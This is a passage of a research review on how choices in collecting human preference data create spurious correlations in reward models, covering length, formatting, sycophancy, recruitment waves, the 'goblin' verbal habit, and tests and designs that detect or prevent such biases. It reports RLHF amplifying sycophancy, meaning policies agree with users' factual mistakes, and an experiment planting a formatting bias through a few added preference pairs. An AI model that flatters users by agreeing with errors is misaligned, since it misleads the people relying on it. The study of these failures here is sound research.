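**Response source.** In PRISM, the source of a response mattered most. The first turn of each conversation drew on 21 models, and the reward models consistently scored some of these models higher than others. When a response from a usually favored model lost, the reward models did moderately worse on pairs they had trained on and much worse on pairs they hadn't. Verhoeven and colleagues conclude that the reward models associated each model's style with winning or losing, then memorised the exceptions. In Community Alignment, a single model wrote all the responses, so this clue wasn't available.

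The reward models' inputs did not include the names of the response sources, so their scores must have depended on something in the text, but it may not have been style. Their ranking of the 21 models closely matched the human ranking, with a rank correlation above 0.8. None of the 84 features measured whether an answer was correct. If some models write better answers, a reward model that scored answers on quality would also seem to favor those models.

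**Recruitment wave.** In Community Alignment, the rater's background had more influence than length or refusals. Most of that influence came from raters with at most a secondary education, whose choices the reward models predicted much worse when those choices weren't in the training data. These raters' English was as good as the others', and they discussed similar topics, but nearly all of them had joined in a second recruitment wave, which the dataset's creators ran to include more people with less education. Verhoeven and colleagues therefore count the recruitment wave among the dataset artefacts that reward models memorise.

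The effects of wave and education are almost impossible to separate in this dataset. About 13% of raters had little education and joined in the second wave, while only 2% had little education and joined in the first. The second wave's procedure may have changed the labels, or people with less education may have different preferences, in which case the correlation isn't spurious. The reward models may also have predicted this group badly simply because it is small and they learned mostly from everyone else.

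Response length and compliance influenced the reward models more on held-out pairs than on training pairs. The models did well on new pairs if the longer or more compliant response had won, but they had to memorise cases where a brief answer or a refusal had won. The team found the same pattern in PRISM with a sparse autoencoder, a network that breaks a model's internal representation of a text into a few interpretable features. In the pairs with the highest counterfactual memorisation, the chosen response was brief, sometimes a single word.

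Verhoeven and colleagues call this overgeneralisation, but a reward model that gave length exactly the right weight could produce similar results. Suppose people pick the longer answer 60% of the time and the reward model has learned this. For a new pair, it gives the rater's choice a probability of 0.6 if the longer answer won and 0.4 if the shorter one did. If memorisation raises both probabilities to 0.9, counterfactual memorisation is 0.3 when the longer answer won and 0.5 when the shorter one did. We can therefore use the measure to identify which features a reward model uses, but we need a separate standard to decide whether it uses them too much.

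The effect of preference strength is also open to interpretation. The trained reward models were most accurate on pairs where raters had a strong preference, but on PRISM pairs they hadn't trained on, they were hardly more accurate for strong preferences than for weaker ones. The researchers think the models used memory on easy cases that they should have used for hard ones. In PRISM, the training loss took preference strength into account, which may have contributed. That can't explain the similar pattern in Community Alignment, where the researchers estimated preference strength afterwards from prompts that several people had rated.

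The paper describes all its results as associations, not causal estimates. The average for each pair is also noisy because it comes from only five held-out models. A smaller repetition with a 3-billion-parameter model produced much the same ranking of features, so the findings don't seem to be specific to the smallest model.

### Comparing reward models with people

In *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025) use human judgments as the standard for reward models by having both judge the same controlled pairs of answers. They tested five features: length, structure (such as bulleted lists), jargon, sycophancy and vagueness. For each feature, they took 100 questions and had a language model rewrite an answer to exaggerate the feature, then rewrite the result to remove it. They compared the two rewrites with each other, rather than with the original, so that traces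 of machine rewriting would not influence the result. Three people judged each pair, and the majority choice was used as the human judgment.

The four reward models, from the Gemma and Llama families, were all trained on Skywork, a popular preference dataset. On average, they preferred the structured answer in 89.5% of pairs and the longer one in 60.1%. Averaged over the five features, their preference differed from the human majority's in 39.4% of pairs. They disagreed with people in more than half of the pairs for jargon and vagueness, but in only about 15% for structure. The preference for structure was the strongest in the study, and people mostly shared it.

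The team also tested three commercial judge models, which had a different weakness. The models picked the sycophantic answer in roughly 75–85% of pairs, whereas people picked it about half the time. A developer who used such a model to label preference pairs would put its preference for sycophancy into the data.

Bharadwaj and colleagues examined 2,500 examples from the Skywork training data to look for the origin of the reward models' preferences. When only one of the two responses was structured, it was chosen 65.5% of the time, and when only one contained jargon, it was chosen 54.4% of the time. They also calculated how strongly each feature correlated with the verdicts on the controlled pairs. The average correlation across the five features was −0.12 for people and +0.36 for the reward model. The −0.12 comes from the controlled pairs, so it doesn't describe the labels that the reward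 models trained on.

The researchers suggest that reward models amplify small imbalances in their training data. Part of this apparent amplification comes from counting which answer scores higher and ignoring by how much. A reward model that perfectly learned the 54.4% win rate for jargon would add only 0.18 to the score of an answer with jargon. If two answers differed in nothing else, it would still score the one with jargon higher every time, giving a preference rate of 100%. But this way of counting can't explain why the two averages have opposite signs. On the whole, people slightly disliked the exaggerated features, while the reward models scored answers with them higher.

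The study also doesn't show which collection step created the imbalances. Skywork combines several datasets with different prompts, raters and response sources. Structured answers may have won because people like structure, because stronger models use more lists, or because a judge model picked them. The study did not train reward models on versions of the data that differed in only one of these respects. It reduced the bias for some features by training on additional pairs, a method discussed in a later section.

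### Preferences that come from the base model

A reward model's bias may come entirely from pretraining rather than from preference data. Developers usually build a reward model by adapting a language model that has already learned from huge amounts of text. *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* (Christian, Thompson and colleagues, 2026) studied ten leading reward models built on either Llama or Gemma. The study asked them questions such as "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" and recorded the score they gave every possible one-word answer.

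Reward models built on Llama gave relatively high scores to words about individual achievement, such as "success" and "freedom", while those built on Gemma gave relatively high scores to words about relationships, such as "love" and "friends". The underlying language models showed the same difference before any reward training. The difference persisted in new reward models built on each family and trained on the same preference data with the same settings.

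If four reward models trained on the same data share a preference, it could come from the data or from something their base models have in common. The same applies to the preference for long answers in Verhoeven and colleagues' experiment, because all their reward models started from Llama. Researchers can separate the two explanations by keeping the base model fixed and changing the data.

### Planting a preference for lists

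Zhang, Xiong and colleagues (2024), in *From Lists to Emojis*, tested whether reward models learn to favour bold text and lists. They started with a version of UltraFeedback and removed every pair containing the format. They then added a small number of pairs whose two responses were identical except for the format, always labelling the formatted one as preferred. They tested the reward models trained on this data on 200 new pairs that also differed only in format.

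| Share of added pairs | Formatted answer wins, bold | Formatted answer wins, lists |
|---|---|---|
| None | 57.5% | 51.0% |
| 0.14% | 61.0% | 71.5% |
| 0.35% | 66.0% | 74.0% |
| 0.70% | 88.0% | 77.5% |

Only the added pairs changed, so they must have caused the increase. But a dataset with 0.7% biased pairs won't necessarily have this problem. The team had deleted all other pairs containing the format, so the added pairs were the only examples of it, and the formatted answer won in every one. In an ordinary dataset, formatted answers also lose some comparisons, which would limit the effect. Even with no added pairs, the model slightly preferred bold text, which may come from the base model.

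The planted pairs resemble data from a collection procedure that labels the response from one source the winner without comparing the answers. But the researchers chose the bias themselves, so the experiment can't measure how often real procedures produce such a bias.

### How policy training amplifies a rewarded feature

Once a reward model favors a feature, the policy will usually produce more of it. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, derive by how much. Let $p$ be the share of the starting model's responses to a prompt that have the feature, and $p'$ the share after ideal training. Let $m_1$ be the average of $e^{r/\beta}$ among the starting model's responses with the feature, and $m_0$ the average among those without it. Then

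$$p' - p = \frac{p(1-p)(m_1 - m_0)}{p\,m_1 + (1-p)\,m_0}$$

The feature becomes more common exactly when $m_1$ is greater than $m_0$. If $p$ is zero, the share stays at zero, because this kind of training only reweights responses that the starting model could already write. But a very rare feature can become dominant. Suppose 1% of responses have a feature that adds 0.85 to the reward and has no other effect on it. With $\beta = 0.5$, training raises the share to 5%. With $\beta = 0.1$, it reaches 98%.

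Comparing average rewards can therefore be misleading, because the exponential gives extra weight to the highest scores. Suppose every answer that corrects a user's mistake has a reward of 1. Of the answers that agree with the mistake, 90% have a reward of 0 and 10% have a reward of 3, so their average is 0.3. If the starting model agrees half the time, training with $\beta = 2$ lowers the rate of agreement to 45%, but training with $\beta = 0.5$ raises it to 85%. A developer who checked only the averages, or only a lightly trained policy, would expect sycophancy to fall.

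To test the theory, Shapira and colleagues used factual questions in which the user suggests a wrong answer. They generated 64 agreeing and 64 correcting responses to each question and scored them with public reward models. On roughly 30–40% of the questions, agreeing responses had the higher average reward. They then had a different model write several answers to each question and kept the one with the highest reward (best-of-$N$ sampling). As the number of answers grew, sycophancy rose on the questions where agreeing responses had higher average rewards and fell on the others, as the theory predicted.

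The experiment links rewards to behaviour but doesn't trace the rewards back to a collection step. Shapira and colleagues suggest that people who rate answers to their own prompts may share a misconception in the prompt and prefer answers that agree with it. They predict that independent raters would produce rewards that favour sycophancy less, but haven't tested this.

### When a policy's outputs become training data

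Zhang and colleagues examined how their planted bias affected the policy. After ordinary direct preference optimisation, the policy used more bold text and lists than before, even with the reward model that had trained on no formatted pairs. Removing a format from preference data therefore doesn't necessarily stop a policy from overusing it.

They also tried an iterative version, in which the policy generates new answers, the reward model selects the best and worst, and the policy trains on those pairs before generating the next batch. One round with 20,000 prompts produced about as much formatting as the ordinary method did with 60,000, and later rounds produced more. Each batch is a new preference dataset whose responses already carry the bias from the previous round. PPO, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm that also scores the policy's new answers during training, increased formatting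 more than the ordinary method did too.

Human raters could in principle correct a policy's habit when they compare its answers, but this becomes harder as the habit spreads. If a share $p$ of answers has some feature, two random answers to the same prompt differ in that feature with probability $2p(1-p)$. Half of the pairs differ when $p$ is 50%, but fewer than one in ten do when it is 95%. The feature may then correlate only weakly with the labels even if raters dislike it, because almost every answer has it.

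### The goblin habit

OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) describes how a verbal habit spread through several generations of its models. After the launch of GPT-5.1, use of the word "goblin" in ChatGPT rose by 175% and use of "gremlin" by 52%. The company saw a larger increase with GPT-5.4 and traced much of it to users who had chosen a "Nerdy" personality. This personality produced 2.5% of all responses but 66.7% of the mentions of goblins, about 78 times the rate per response in the rest of ChatGPT's output.

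OpenAI then compared training outputs that contained "goblin" or "gremlin" with outputs for the same task that did not. One reward signal, designed to encourage the Nerdy personality, tended to score the outputs with these words higher in 76.2% of the audited datasets. OpenAI applied this reward only when the model was instructed to be nerdy, but mentions of the creatures rose by nearly the same proportion without those instructions.

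The habit also got into later training data. OpenAI describes a loop in which rewarded answers contain a verbal tic, the model uses the tic more often, and developers then use some of its answers for supervised fine-tuning, which trains a model to imitate them. The company found many such answers in the data for GPT-5.5, along with too many mentions of raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons. GPT-5.5 launched without the Nerdy personality, yet it mentioned goblins and gremlins more often than GPT-5.4 did.

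OpenAI retired the personality in March 2026, removed the reward signal and filtered creature words out of its training data. GPT-5.4 Thinking mentioned creatures less often after the personality was retired, which supports the link between the two. GPT-5.5 had started training before OpenAI found the cause, so OpenAI added an instruction to its coding tool, Codex, to suppress mentions of creatures.

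The first cause OpenAI identifies is a reward signal that favored creatures. In its account, OpenAI doesn't explain why the signal favored them or whether preference pairs helped create it, and it doesn't show a biased sample of prompts, raters or labels. Data collection became part of the problem only when the model's own answers entered the fine-tuning data. OpenAI notes that such answers could also spread a habit through preference data, but the examples it reports finding were in the fine-tuning data.

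### How directly does the evidence implicate data collection?

The evidence is strongest where researchers changed one collection decision and measured the resulting model. From most to least direct, the main findings are:

1. Huang and Goyal's comparison of assumed and scored labels comes closest to a test of an ordinary collection decision, because developers use both procedures and the responses stayed the same.
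2. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar's two experiments also changed the data directly, but they used partly synthetic labels and did not extend to policies.
3. Zhang and colleagues followed a bias from preference pairs to a reward model and then to a policy, but they planted the bias themselves.
4. Verhoeven and colleagues found apparent traces of real decisions, namely the use of many response sources and a second recruitment wave. These are associations, and differences in answer quality or in people's preferences could also explain them.
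5. The GPT-4o update involved a real source of data, optional feedback from users, but OpenAI had changed several things at once.
6. Bharadwaj and colleagues connected reward models' preferences with imbalances in real training data, without establishing what caused the imbalances.
7. The sycophancy experiments by Shapira and colleagues and the goblin case show how rewards change a policy's behaviour. Neither identifies a collection step that produced the rewards.
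8. The chain that Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk propose, from strained raters to a changed policy, is still a hypothesis.

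## How can a correlation made by data collection be detected?

Researchers who plant a bias in a dataset know what to look for, but most developers start with a finished dataset and only a suspicion that something is wrong with it. The simplest tests need only that dataset, or a model trained on it, and can reveal that something other than the intended reason predicts the labels. Showing that a collection step caused the correlation requires the discarded records, new labels, or another round of collection with one step changed.

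### Hiding the prompt

In a partial-input test, researchers hide part of the input and check whether a model can still predict the labels. An early use was in natural language inference, where the task is to predict whether one sentence implies a second. *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data* (2018) describes a simple word-based classifier that correctly labelled a significant portion of the test examples using only the second sentence. Crowdworkers had written those second sentences, and the framing of their task may have led them to write in recognisable patterns.

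In natural language inference, a model that succeeds without seeing the first sentence must be using giveaways in the dataset. Success without the prompt doesn't prove the same about preference data, because people can often see that one answer is clearer or more accurate without reading the question. In *What's In My Human Feedback?*, Movva, Milli and colleagues (2026) predicted preference labels from numerical representations of the text. The responses alone gave an average AUC of 0.717, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect prediction. Adding the prompt raised this to at most 0.726.

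That small gain doesn't mean raters ignored the prompts. An answer often reveals the question, for example when it begins by discussing a trip to Rome on a budget of $1,000. The statistical model may also have been too simple to use the prompt well. On HH-RLHF, adding the prompt raised the model's AUC from 0.647 to 0.674, while a fully trained reward model reached 0.789.

A partial-input test can fail to find a spurious correlation that is in the dataset. Feng, Wallace and Boyd-Graber (2019), in *Misleading Failures of Partial-input Baselines*, built datasets with trivial patterns that appear only when a model sees the whole input. In preference data, if raters favour jargon only in answers to specialised questions, a test that hides the questions could miss the pattern. When a test does find a pattern, it shows only that a model could use it, a point that *Partial-input baselines show that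 NLI models can ignore context, but they don't* (2022) makes in its title.

### Swapping the prompt

Researchers can test how much a trained reward model's scores depend on the prompt by keeping a pair of responses and changing the prompt. Mao, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Information-Theoretic Reward Decomposition for Generalizable RLHF*, did this with QRM-Llama3-8B, a public reward model, replacing the original prompts with random ones from its training data. The score gaps between paired responses stayed centred on their original values, even though the responses no longer answered the prompt.

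Mao and colleagues also split each gap into a part that depends on the prompt and a part $g$ that does not. If $\Delta(x')$ is the score gap under prompt $x'$, they choose $g$ so that

$$\mathbb{E}_{x'}\big[\sigma(\Delta(x') - g)\big] = \tfrac12$$

where the average gives more weight to prompts that are likelier to have produced the two responses. Suppose three equally likely prompts give gaps of 3, 1 and −1. Then $g = 1$, and if the original prompt gave the gap of 3, the other 2 points depend on the prompt. Mao and colleagues regard a large $g$ as prejudice, but an answer with a glaring factual error deserves a lower score under almost any prompt.

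A fairer version uses prompts that change which response should win. *RMGAP* (2026) describes a benchmark with four responses in different styles and a prompt written to suit each one. For example, one prompt asks for a precise legal definition of armed robbery, and another asks for an explanation for teenagers at a safety workshop. A reward model that ignored the prompt would rank the four responses the same way for every prompt. Three Skywork reward models averaged between 65% and 70%, so they used the prompt but often failed to favor the response that suited it.

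In *RRM*, Liu, Xiong and colleagues (2024) turned prompt swapping into a training method. They divide the causes of a label into a contextual signal, which is how well each response serves the prompt, and artefacts, which depend only on the responses. Ordinary training can't separate the two when they always occur together, so they combined each prompt with responses from two other randomly chosen records. They labelled the new pairs by rule, so that a response written for the prompt beats one written for another prompt, and two responses written for other prompts tie.

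This produces 14 extra pairs per record. The team kept only those that an ordinary reward model got substantially wrong, and adding them expanded the dataset from about 700,000 pairs to 2.4 million. Average accuracy on RewardBench, a test of reward models, rose from 80.6% to 84.2%, although accuracy on reasoning fell from 94.6% to 90.6%. Policies trained with the new reward model wrote shorter answers, averaging 1,723 characters instead of 2,416.

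To check that the method removed artefacts, Liu and colleagues added the phrase "Sure, here is the response:" to 10% of chosen responses and retrained both kinds of reward model. When the models picked the best of several answers, the new kind chose answers with the phrase less often. But a flexible reward model could fit all the added pairs and still score answers with the phrase higher whenever both answers are on topic, because the original pairs stay in the data. The tie rule also counts every quality that doesn't depend on the prompt as an artefact, including clear prose.

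### Removing the image

A partial-input test is more revealing for reward models that score answers about images, because an answer's accuracy usually depends on the image. Li, Wen and colleagues (2025) trained reward models on three preference datasets that include images, with and without the images, in *The Devil Is in the Details*. The table shows each model's accuracy on new pairs from the dataset it was trained on.

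| Images available | VLFeedback | POVID | RLHF-V |
|---|---|---|---|
| In training and testing | 87.1% | 100.0% | 87.0% |
| In training only | 82.5% | 98.8% | 84.3% |
| Never | 85.4% | 99.5% | 85.5% |

Removing the images barely changed accuracy. But the ordinary reward models' average accuracy fell from 91.4% to 68.1% when each was tested on the two datasets it hadn't been trained on. One model trained on POVID did slightly worse than guessing.

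POVID's near-perfect score plausibly comes from how its creators made the rejected answers. They inserted false details into good answers, which often added descriptions unrelated to the question. A reward model could learn to penalise irrelevant description without using the image. The models without images remained highly accurate when Li and colleagues balanced the lengths of chosen and rejected answers, so length isn't the whole explanation.

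The team then used the text-only models to sort pairs from the unfamiliar datasets. Ordinary reward models were on average 39.5 percentage points less accurate on pairs the text-only model got wrong than on pairs it got right, but some of those pairs may be hard for any model. Retraining with more weight on pairs where text alone fails gave better evidence, raising average accuracy on unfamiliar datasets from 68.1% to 78.5%. This suggests that text-only shortcuts contributed to the poor transfer, but tracing a shortcut to a collection step still requires knowing how the pairs were made, as with POVID.

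### Finding features nobody chose in advance

Partial-input tests don't identify which feature is responsible. WIMHF, a method from Movva and colleagues, searches for features without a predefined list of candidates. It converts each response into a list of 1,536 numbers representing its meaning and subtracts one response's list from the other's. A sparse autoencoder then learns to reconstruct these differences from 32 features, with about four active in any one pair. A language model describes each feature from five pairs in which that feature is strong, and another model checks the description on 300 new pairs.

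Movva and colleagues define a dataset's measurable preferences as the features that differ between paired responses, and its expressed preferences as the features that predict the labels. If both answers in every pair have the same tone, the labels can't show which tone people like. Finding measurable preferences requires no labels, so a developer can check for missing variation before paying raters. The method then finds expressed preferences with a logistic regression that controls for length.

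PRISM and Community Alignment both told participants to start conversations about values, but PRISM took responses from 21 models, while Community Alignment asked one model for four answers reflecting diverse values. PRISM's response pairs differ mainly in style, tone and whether the model engages with the topic, while Community Alignment's differ more in content. Differences in how raters judged can't explain this, because the comparison uses no labels, but different prompts could contribute.

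The table lists some expressed preferences. Each figure is the change in win rate, in percentage points, for a response that shows the feature more than the response it is compared with.

| Dataset | Feature | Change |
|---|---|---|
| LMArena (public votes on chatbots) | Refuses the request | −31 |
| LMArena | Uses headings, lists or bold text | +19 |
| HH-RLHF | Goes along with a violent or illegal request | −14 |
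| HH-RLHF | Expresses uncertainty or deflects | −14 |
| PRISM | Asserts definite opinions instead of staying neutral | −8 |
| Reddit | Gives a definite, unqualified answer | +8 |
| Community Alignment | Emphasises environmental sustainability | −34 |

The analysis also covered PKU-SafeRLHF, a safety dataset, and the mixture used to train the model Tulu 3. Direct answers and structured formatting tended to win across datasets, but many other preferences reversed from one dataset to another. For example, flippant jokes helped a response on Reddit and LMArena but hurt it in HH-RLHF. A developer who merges these datasets may therefore be training on contradictory labels.

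If a correlation reverses between datasets, that doesn't prove data collection caused it, because the people, prompts, responses and instructions all differ. The analysis also selected pairs by their labels. For Reddit, it kept only pairs in which the winning comment had at least ten upvotes and twice as many as the loser, and for PRISM it compared only the top-ranked response with the bottom-ranked one. Both choices can make preferences look stronger, so effect sizes aren't directly comparable across datasets.

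The sustainability result is a clearer candidate for a spurious correlation. Three quarters of Community Alignment's raters describe themselves as politically centrist or left-leaning, so hostility to environmentalism probably doesn't explain it. In Movva and colleagues' examples, the losing answers raised sustainability when someone had asked for formal outfits or help building a website. The request for diverse values probably led to answers that mentioned sustainability where it was irrelevant. The correlation might shrink or reverse if the dataset had more prompts about reducing waste.

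WIMHF can also help identify which pairs contribute to a behaviour. A reward model trained on LMArena data scored 8.9% on a safety test where guessing would score 25%. After Movva and colleagues reversed the labels of the 1,000 pairs that most strongly showed a preference for an unsafe answer over a refusal, the score rose to 46.2%. The labels therefore affected the reward model, but they may have accurately recorded what LMArena's users wanted. Movva and colleagues caution that the features WIMHF finds may not cause people's choices, but add that models can still learn them.

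The method also misses a lot in some datasets. Its features captured 93% of a full reward model's improvement over guessing on LMArena, but only 30% on HH-RLHF. It excludes questions with objectively correct answers, because the representations it uses are unlikely to encode correctness.

### Comparing kept and discarded pairs

None of these tests examines selection directly. To do that, a developer should save the discarded pairs and train two classifiers to predict which pairs were kept, one given only the prompt and responses and the other also given the label. If the label improves the prediction, selection probably depended on it.

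The earlier quality check discarded half of the pairs in which a plain response beat a polished one. If each kind of response won equally often beforehand, 75% of these pairs survived overall. Separating them by label shows that the filter kept every pair the polished response won and half of those it lost. The logarithm of the ratio between those two rates is the spurious bonus for polish calculated earlier. But the label can also help a classifier predict which pairs were kept when selection depended only on the text, if the classifier misses the property that mattered. For example, a filter for length would appear to depend on the label if the classifier can't measure length and length also predicts winning.

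Win rates among the discarded pairs provide another clue. Suppose longer answers win 70% of the kept pairs. If the filter removed careless raters who chose at random, longer answers should win about 50% of the discarded pairs. If it required agreement with a judge model that favors length, they might win only 30%, as in the earlier example where people were indifferent. A rate well below 50% suggests that the filter removed real choices along with noise, but it could also mean that the filter removed raters who prefer brevity.

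An overlap check counts how often each combination of features occurs. The screen for correctness or polish left 3,000 responses, none of them both wrong and unpolished. If a quarter of the model's responses were both, a random sample of 3,000 would contain about 750 of them. Generating new, unscreened responses to the same prompts would show whether selection caused such a gap or the combination is naturally rare.

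### Holding out a source or a recruitment wave

A random test set contains the same response sources and raters as the training data, so a reward model can score well on it by using shortcuts learned in training. Developers can instead leave out every pair involving one source, train on the rest, and test on the pairs they left out. A large fall in accuracy would suggest that the model had relied on habits of particular sources.

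The held-out pairs may also be harder, for instance because their responses are closer in quality. To check, the developer can train another reward model on an equally large dataset that includes the source, and test both models on the same new pairs. If only the model trained without the source does badly, difficulty can't be the reason. The source may still cover topics that the other data lack, so the developer can then check whether the model's errors tend to favor responses with the suspected stylistic feature.

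The choice of source matters too. *RewardBench 2* (2025) reports that reward models slightly favor text from the language model they were built on, so a source related to the base model could score well even if the reward model had never trained on its responses. Models trained on Tulu's preference data also favored Tulu's responses more than models trained on Skywork's data did.

The same test works for recruitment waves. If a reward model trained on one wave predicts the next badly, the collection procedure may have changed, or the new raters may want different things. As with the spring and autumn contractors, if both groups rate the same pairs under the same instructions and still disagree, they judge differently.

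### Labelling a random sample again

Relabelling gives better evidence of the cause because it changes the labelling procedure while keeping the responses the same. The sample should come from all the pairs, including discarded ones, and the new raters shouldn't see the old labels.

Some labels will change on relabeling even if the original data collection introduced no bias. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten people repeated their own comparisons after three days and preferred the same response 68% of the time. With 75 comparisons, the margin of error is about 11 points either way. Finding 68% agreement between old and new labels therefore doesn't show a bias, and a developer would need to look at the direction of the changes.

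Suppose the longer answer originally won 700 of 1,000 pairs, and relabelling changes the winner in 320 of them. If 160 changes go each way, the longer answer still wins 700, which is what random inconsistency would produce. If 260 go from the longer answer to the shorter one and 60 go the other way, the longer answer wins only 500. Agreement is 68% in both cases, but only the second suggests that the original procedure favored length. The new raters might just prefer shorter answers, so randomly assigning raters to the old and new procedures is a better test.

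### Is it a taste or an artefact?

A finished dataset can't show whether longer answers win because people prefer them or because of how the data was collected. If raters prefer the longer answer in 70% of 1,000 pairs and the developer keeps everything, the records contain 700 wins for longer answers and 300 for shorter ones. If raters are instead indifferent across 1,400 pairs, each kind wins 700, and a filter that discards 400 of the shorter answers' wins at random also leaves 700 and 300. Any calculation on the records would give the same result on average in both cases. Tests on trained models, including counterfactual memorisation and the proposed audit for strain among raters, have the same limit.

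A controlled edit should change only one feature of a response, but a language model making the edit can change others too. In *RATE*, Reber, Richardson and colleagues (2024) used GPT-4o to change whether film reviews began with a vowel, which shouldn't affect their quality, but GPT-4o also corrected spelling. The reward for one misspelled review rose from −7.6 to −5.6 after the edit, which made it look as if starting with a vowel lowered the reward by two points.

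Their solution is to rewrite the text twice. To measure the effect of length on a long answer, for example, they shorten it, lengthen the result again, and compare the two rewrites:

$$\text{effect} = r\big(x, \text{lengthened again}\big) - r\big(x, \text{shortened}\big)$$

Both versions have now been through the editor, so general improvements such as corrected spelling cancel out. In the film review, the second rewrite also had a reward of −5.6, giving an effect of zero. The method assumes that unintended changes don't depend on the direction of the edit and that their effect on the reward adds to the feature's effect. The first assumption may fail for length if making a text longer adds information.

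Reber and colleagues applied this method to several leading reward models and found that length affected scores much less than a comparison of ordinary long and short answers suggested. They conclude that reported length bias may come largely from the data used to measure it. But the method tests reward models, which may have learned a correlation from biased labels. To learn what people prefer, a developer has to show the edited pairs to raters.

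Combining such edits with unfiltered labels can separate three explanations for a 70% win rate:

| Longer answer wins when only length differs | Longer answer wins before filtering | Likely source of the 70% |
|---|---|---|
| 70% | 70% | Raters favor length under these instructions |
| 50% | 70% | Something that accompanies length, such as correctness |
| 50% | 50% | The filter |

In the middle case, the developer can compare equally correct answers of different lengths, or take both answers from one source, and check whether the correlation disappears. Real results will often fall between these cases because several causes can act together.

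The top row still doesn't show whether raters like length or merely use it as a quick guide to quality. Ghafouri and colleagues suggest checking whether a preference survives repetition, rewording and a different order of presentation. They examined 44 cases in which PRISM participants gave identical exchanges noticeably different scores. They judged that in 25 cases the content, such as a greeting, gave people no basis for a preference. In another 14, people could reasonably weigh different considerations. For example, one person scored the same neutral answer about whether Kanye West is a good role model at 87 and later at 54.

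Repetition tests can't detect a misreading that a rater applies consistently. A rater who always reads "helpful" as "informative" will pass every such test, even if the developer meant "useful in practice". Giving a random half of the raters a clearer definition would reveal the misunderstanding. If longer answers lose their advantage in that half, the wording of the original instructions created the advantage.

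## Which ways of collecting data prevent the problem?

Developers can build many of these checks into the procedure before collecting the data. No single design prevents every spurious correlation, because the correlations arise at different steps. Some come from who writes the prompts, others from which responses are paired, and others from what a filter removes.

### Assigning prompts at random

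People who ask different questions may also like different answers. Random assignment breaks the link between prompts and raters' preferences by giving every rater the same chance of receiving each prompt. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar call random allocation across a representative population the gold standard.

When prompts are assigned to raters at random, some raters may judge answers they don't understand. In *Cheems* (2025), a guide to building Chinese reward models, the 29 annotators instead receive prompts that match their expertise and past performance. A lawyer is more likely than a random rater to notice a false claim about a contract. But if only lawyers judge legal answers, we can't use the data to separate what the law requires from what lawyers happen to like. A developer could assign prompts at random among qualified raters, then send a small random share of the legal prompts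 to other people to measure how much the groups' judgements differ.

For Community Alignment, Zhang and colleagues had raters judge answers to prompts written in advance, then answers to prompts they wrote themselves. Comparing the two parts could show how writing the prompt changes the labels, but every rater did them in the same order, so practice or fatigue could also explain a difference. Randomising the order would solve this.

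Where developers can't assign prompts, Kobalczyk and van der Schaar suggest asking raters to explain their choices, or inferring their aims from their background and past use. This helps only if the explanation or background captures what mattered to the choice. Random assignment doesn't change the responses, so it can't separate the effect of length from that of correctness if the longer answer is usually the correct one.

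### Taking both responses from one source

Wang and colleagues used two different models to answer each prompt in HelpSteer3-Preference, so the habits of the better model can predict which response wins. If one model writes both responses, a habit that appears in all its answers can't predict the winner. A developer can still use many models across the dataset, as long as both responses in each pair come from the same one.

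Pairs from the strong model alone are less informative than mixed pairs. In the earlier example, the strong model was correct 80% of the time and the weak one 60%. Mixed pairs therefore contain one correct and one wrong answer 44% of the time, compared with 32% for pairs from the strong model alone. To get 1,000 pairs with one correct and one wrong answer, the developer needs about 3,100 comparisons using only the strong model, instead of about 2,300 using both.

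Taking both answers in a pair from the same model also doesn't guarantee overlap. If the model puts headings in every answer, comparing its answers can't show whether people like headings. Features can also be correlated within one model's answers, for example if it writes longer answers on topics where it is more accurate. Instructions can create correlations too, as the request for diverse values probably did in Community Alignment.

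### Editing one feature at a time

A developer can make length vary separately from correctness by lengthening an answer without changing its content and asking raters to compare the two versions. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar favor targeted interventions like this because changes to a model's architecture, such as adversarial training, have inherent limits when the data lack overlap.

Editing responses can also introduce spurious patterns. *Seed1.5-VL Technical Report* (2025), which describes a model that handles images and text, cites several studies in which reward models learned patterns that distinguish edited responses from originals. The model's developers therefore avoided deliberately inserting errors. Instead, they sampled several answers to questions with known solutions and used existing models to check which were right. Another option is the double rewriting described in the previous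 section, in which both responses are rewritten.

Bharadwaj and colleagues used edited responses to correct reward models trained on Skywork. They looked for pairs in which neither response showed a given feature, such as jargon, and had GPT-4o rewrite the rejected response to exaggerate it. In each new pair, they kept the original chosen response as the preferred one and used the exaggerated response as the rejected one. They then fine-tuned the reward models on these pairs together with ordinary examples from Chatbot Arena.

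After fine-tuning, the reward models disagreed with the human majority on an average of 32.5% of the controlled test pairs, down from 39.4%. Their scores on RewardBench barely changed. Disagreement fell by 22.8 percentage points for vagueness, 17.1 for jargon and 3.4 for length, but it rose from 12.6% to 17.3% for structure and from 40.6% to 44.4% for sycophancy. Bharadwaj and colleagues attribute the increases to overcorrection, because the original models had chosen structured responses about as often as people did, and sycophantic ones less often.

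The labels make overcorrection likely. The exaggerated response always loses, so a reward model can keep lowering its loss by penalising the feature more, and nothing in the new pairs keeps the penalty in line with people's preferences. No rater compared these pairs. Asking raters to judge them would cost more, but the labels would then show whether people like the feature, dislike it or don't care.

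The improvement on the test pairs can't come only from penalising machine-edited text, because both answers in each test pair were rewrites. It could partly come from recognising a language model's exaggerations, since both the training and test pairs contained them.

### Keeping a random sample and weighting it

Developers often have good reasons to filter, but they can let a random sample of responses bypass the filter. For example, a random 10% of responses could skip the screen that removed every response that was neither correct nor polished. From a pool of 4,000 responses, with 1,000 for each combination of correctness and polish, the dataset would then keep all 3,000 that have at least one feature and 100 of the 1,000 that have neither. By itself, this weakens the correlation between correctness and polish only slightly, from −0.50 to −0.41.

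But the developer now knows each response's chance of being kept, and that chance is never zero. Inverse probability weighting gives each response a weight of one divided by that chance. The 100 responses with neither feature get a weight of 10 and the others get a weight of 1, so each of the four kinds has a total weight of 1,000 and the correlation returns to zero.

The price is precision. The 100 heavily weighted responses now supply a quarter of the total weight, so any chance peculiarity among them counts ten times. The usual approximation for the effective sample size is

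$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{\left(\sum w\right)^2}{\sum w^2} = \frac{(3000 \cdot 1 + 100 \cdot 10)^2}{3000 \cdot 1^2 + 100 \cdot 10^2} = \frac{4000^2}{13{,}000} \approx 1231$$

which is about 40% of the 3,100 kept responses. If the screen kept only 1% of the responses with neither feature, the effective sample would be about 5% of those kept. At a keep rate of zero, the dataset contains no such responses, so there is nothing to weight.

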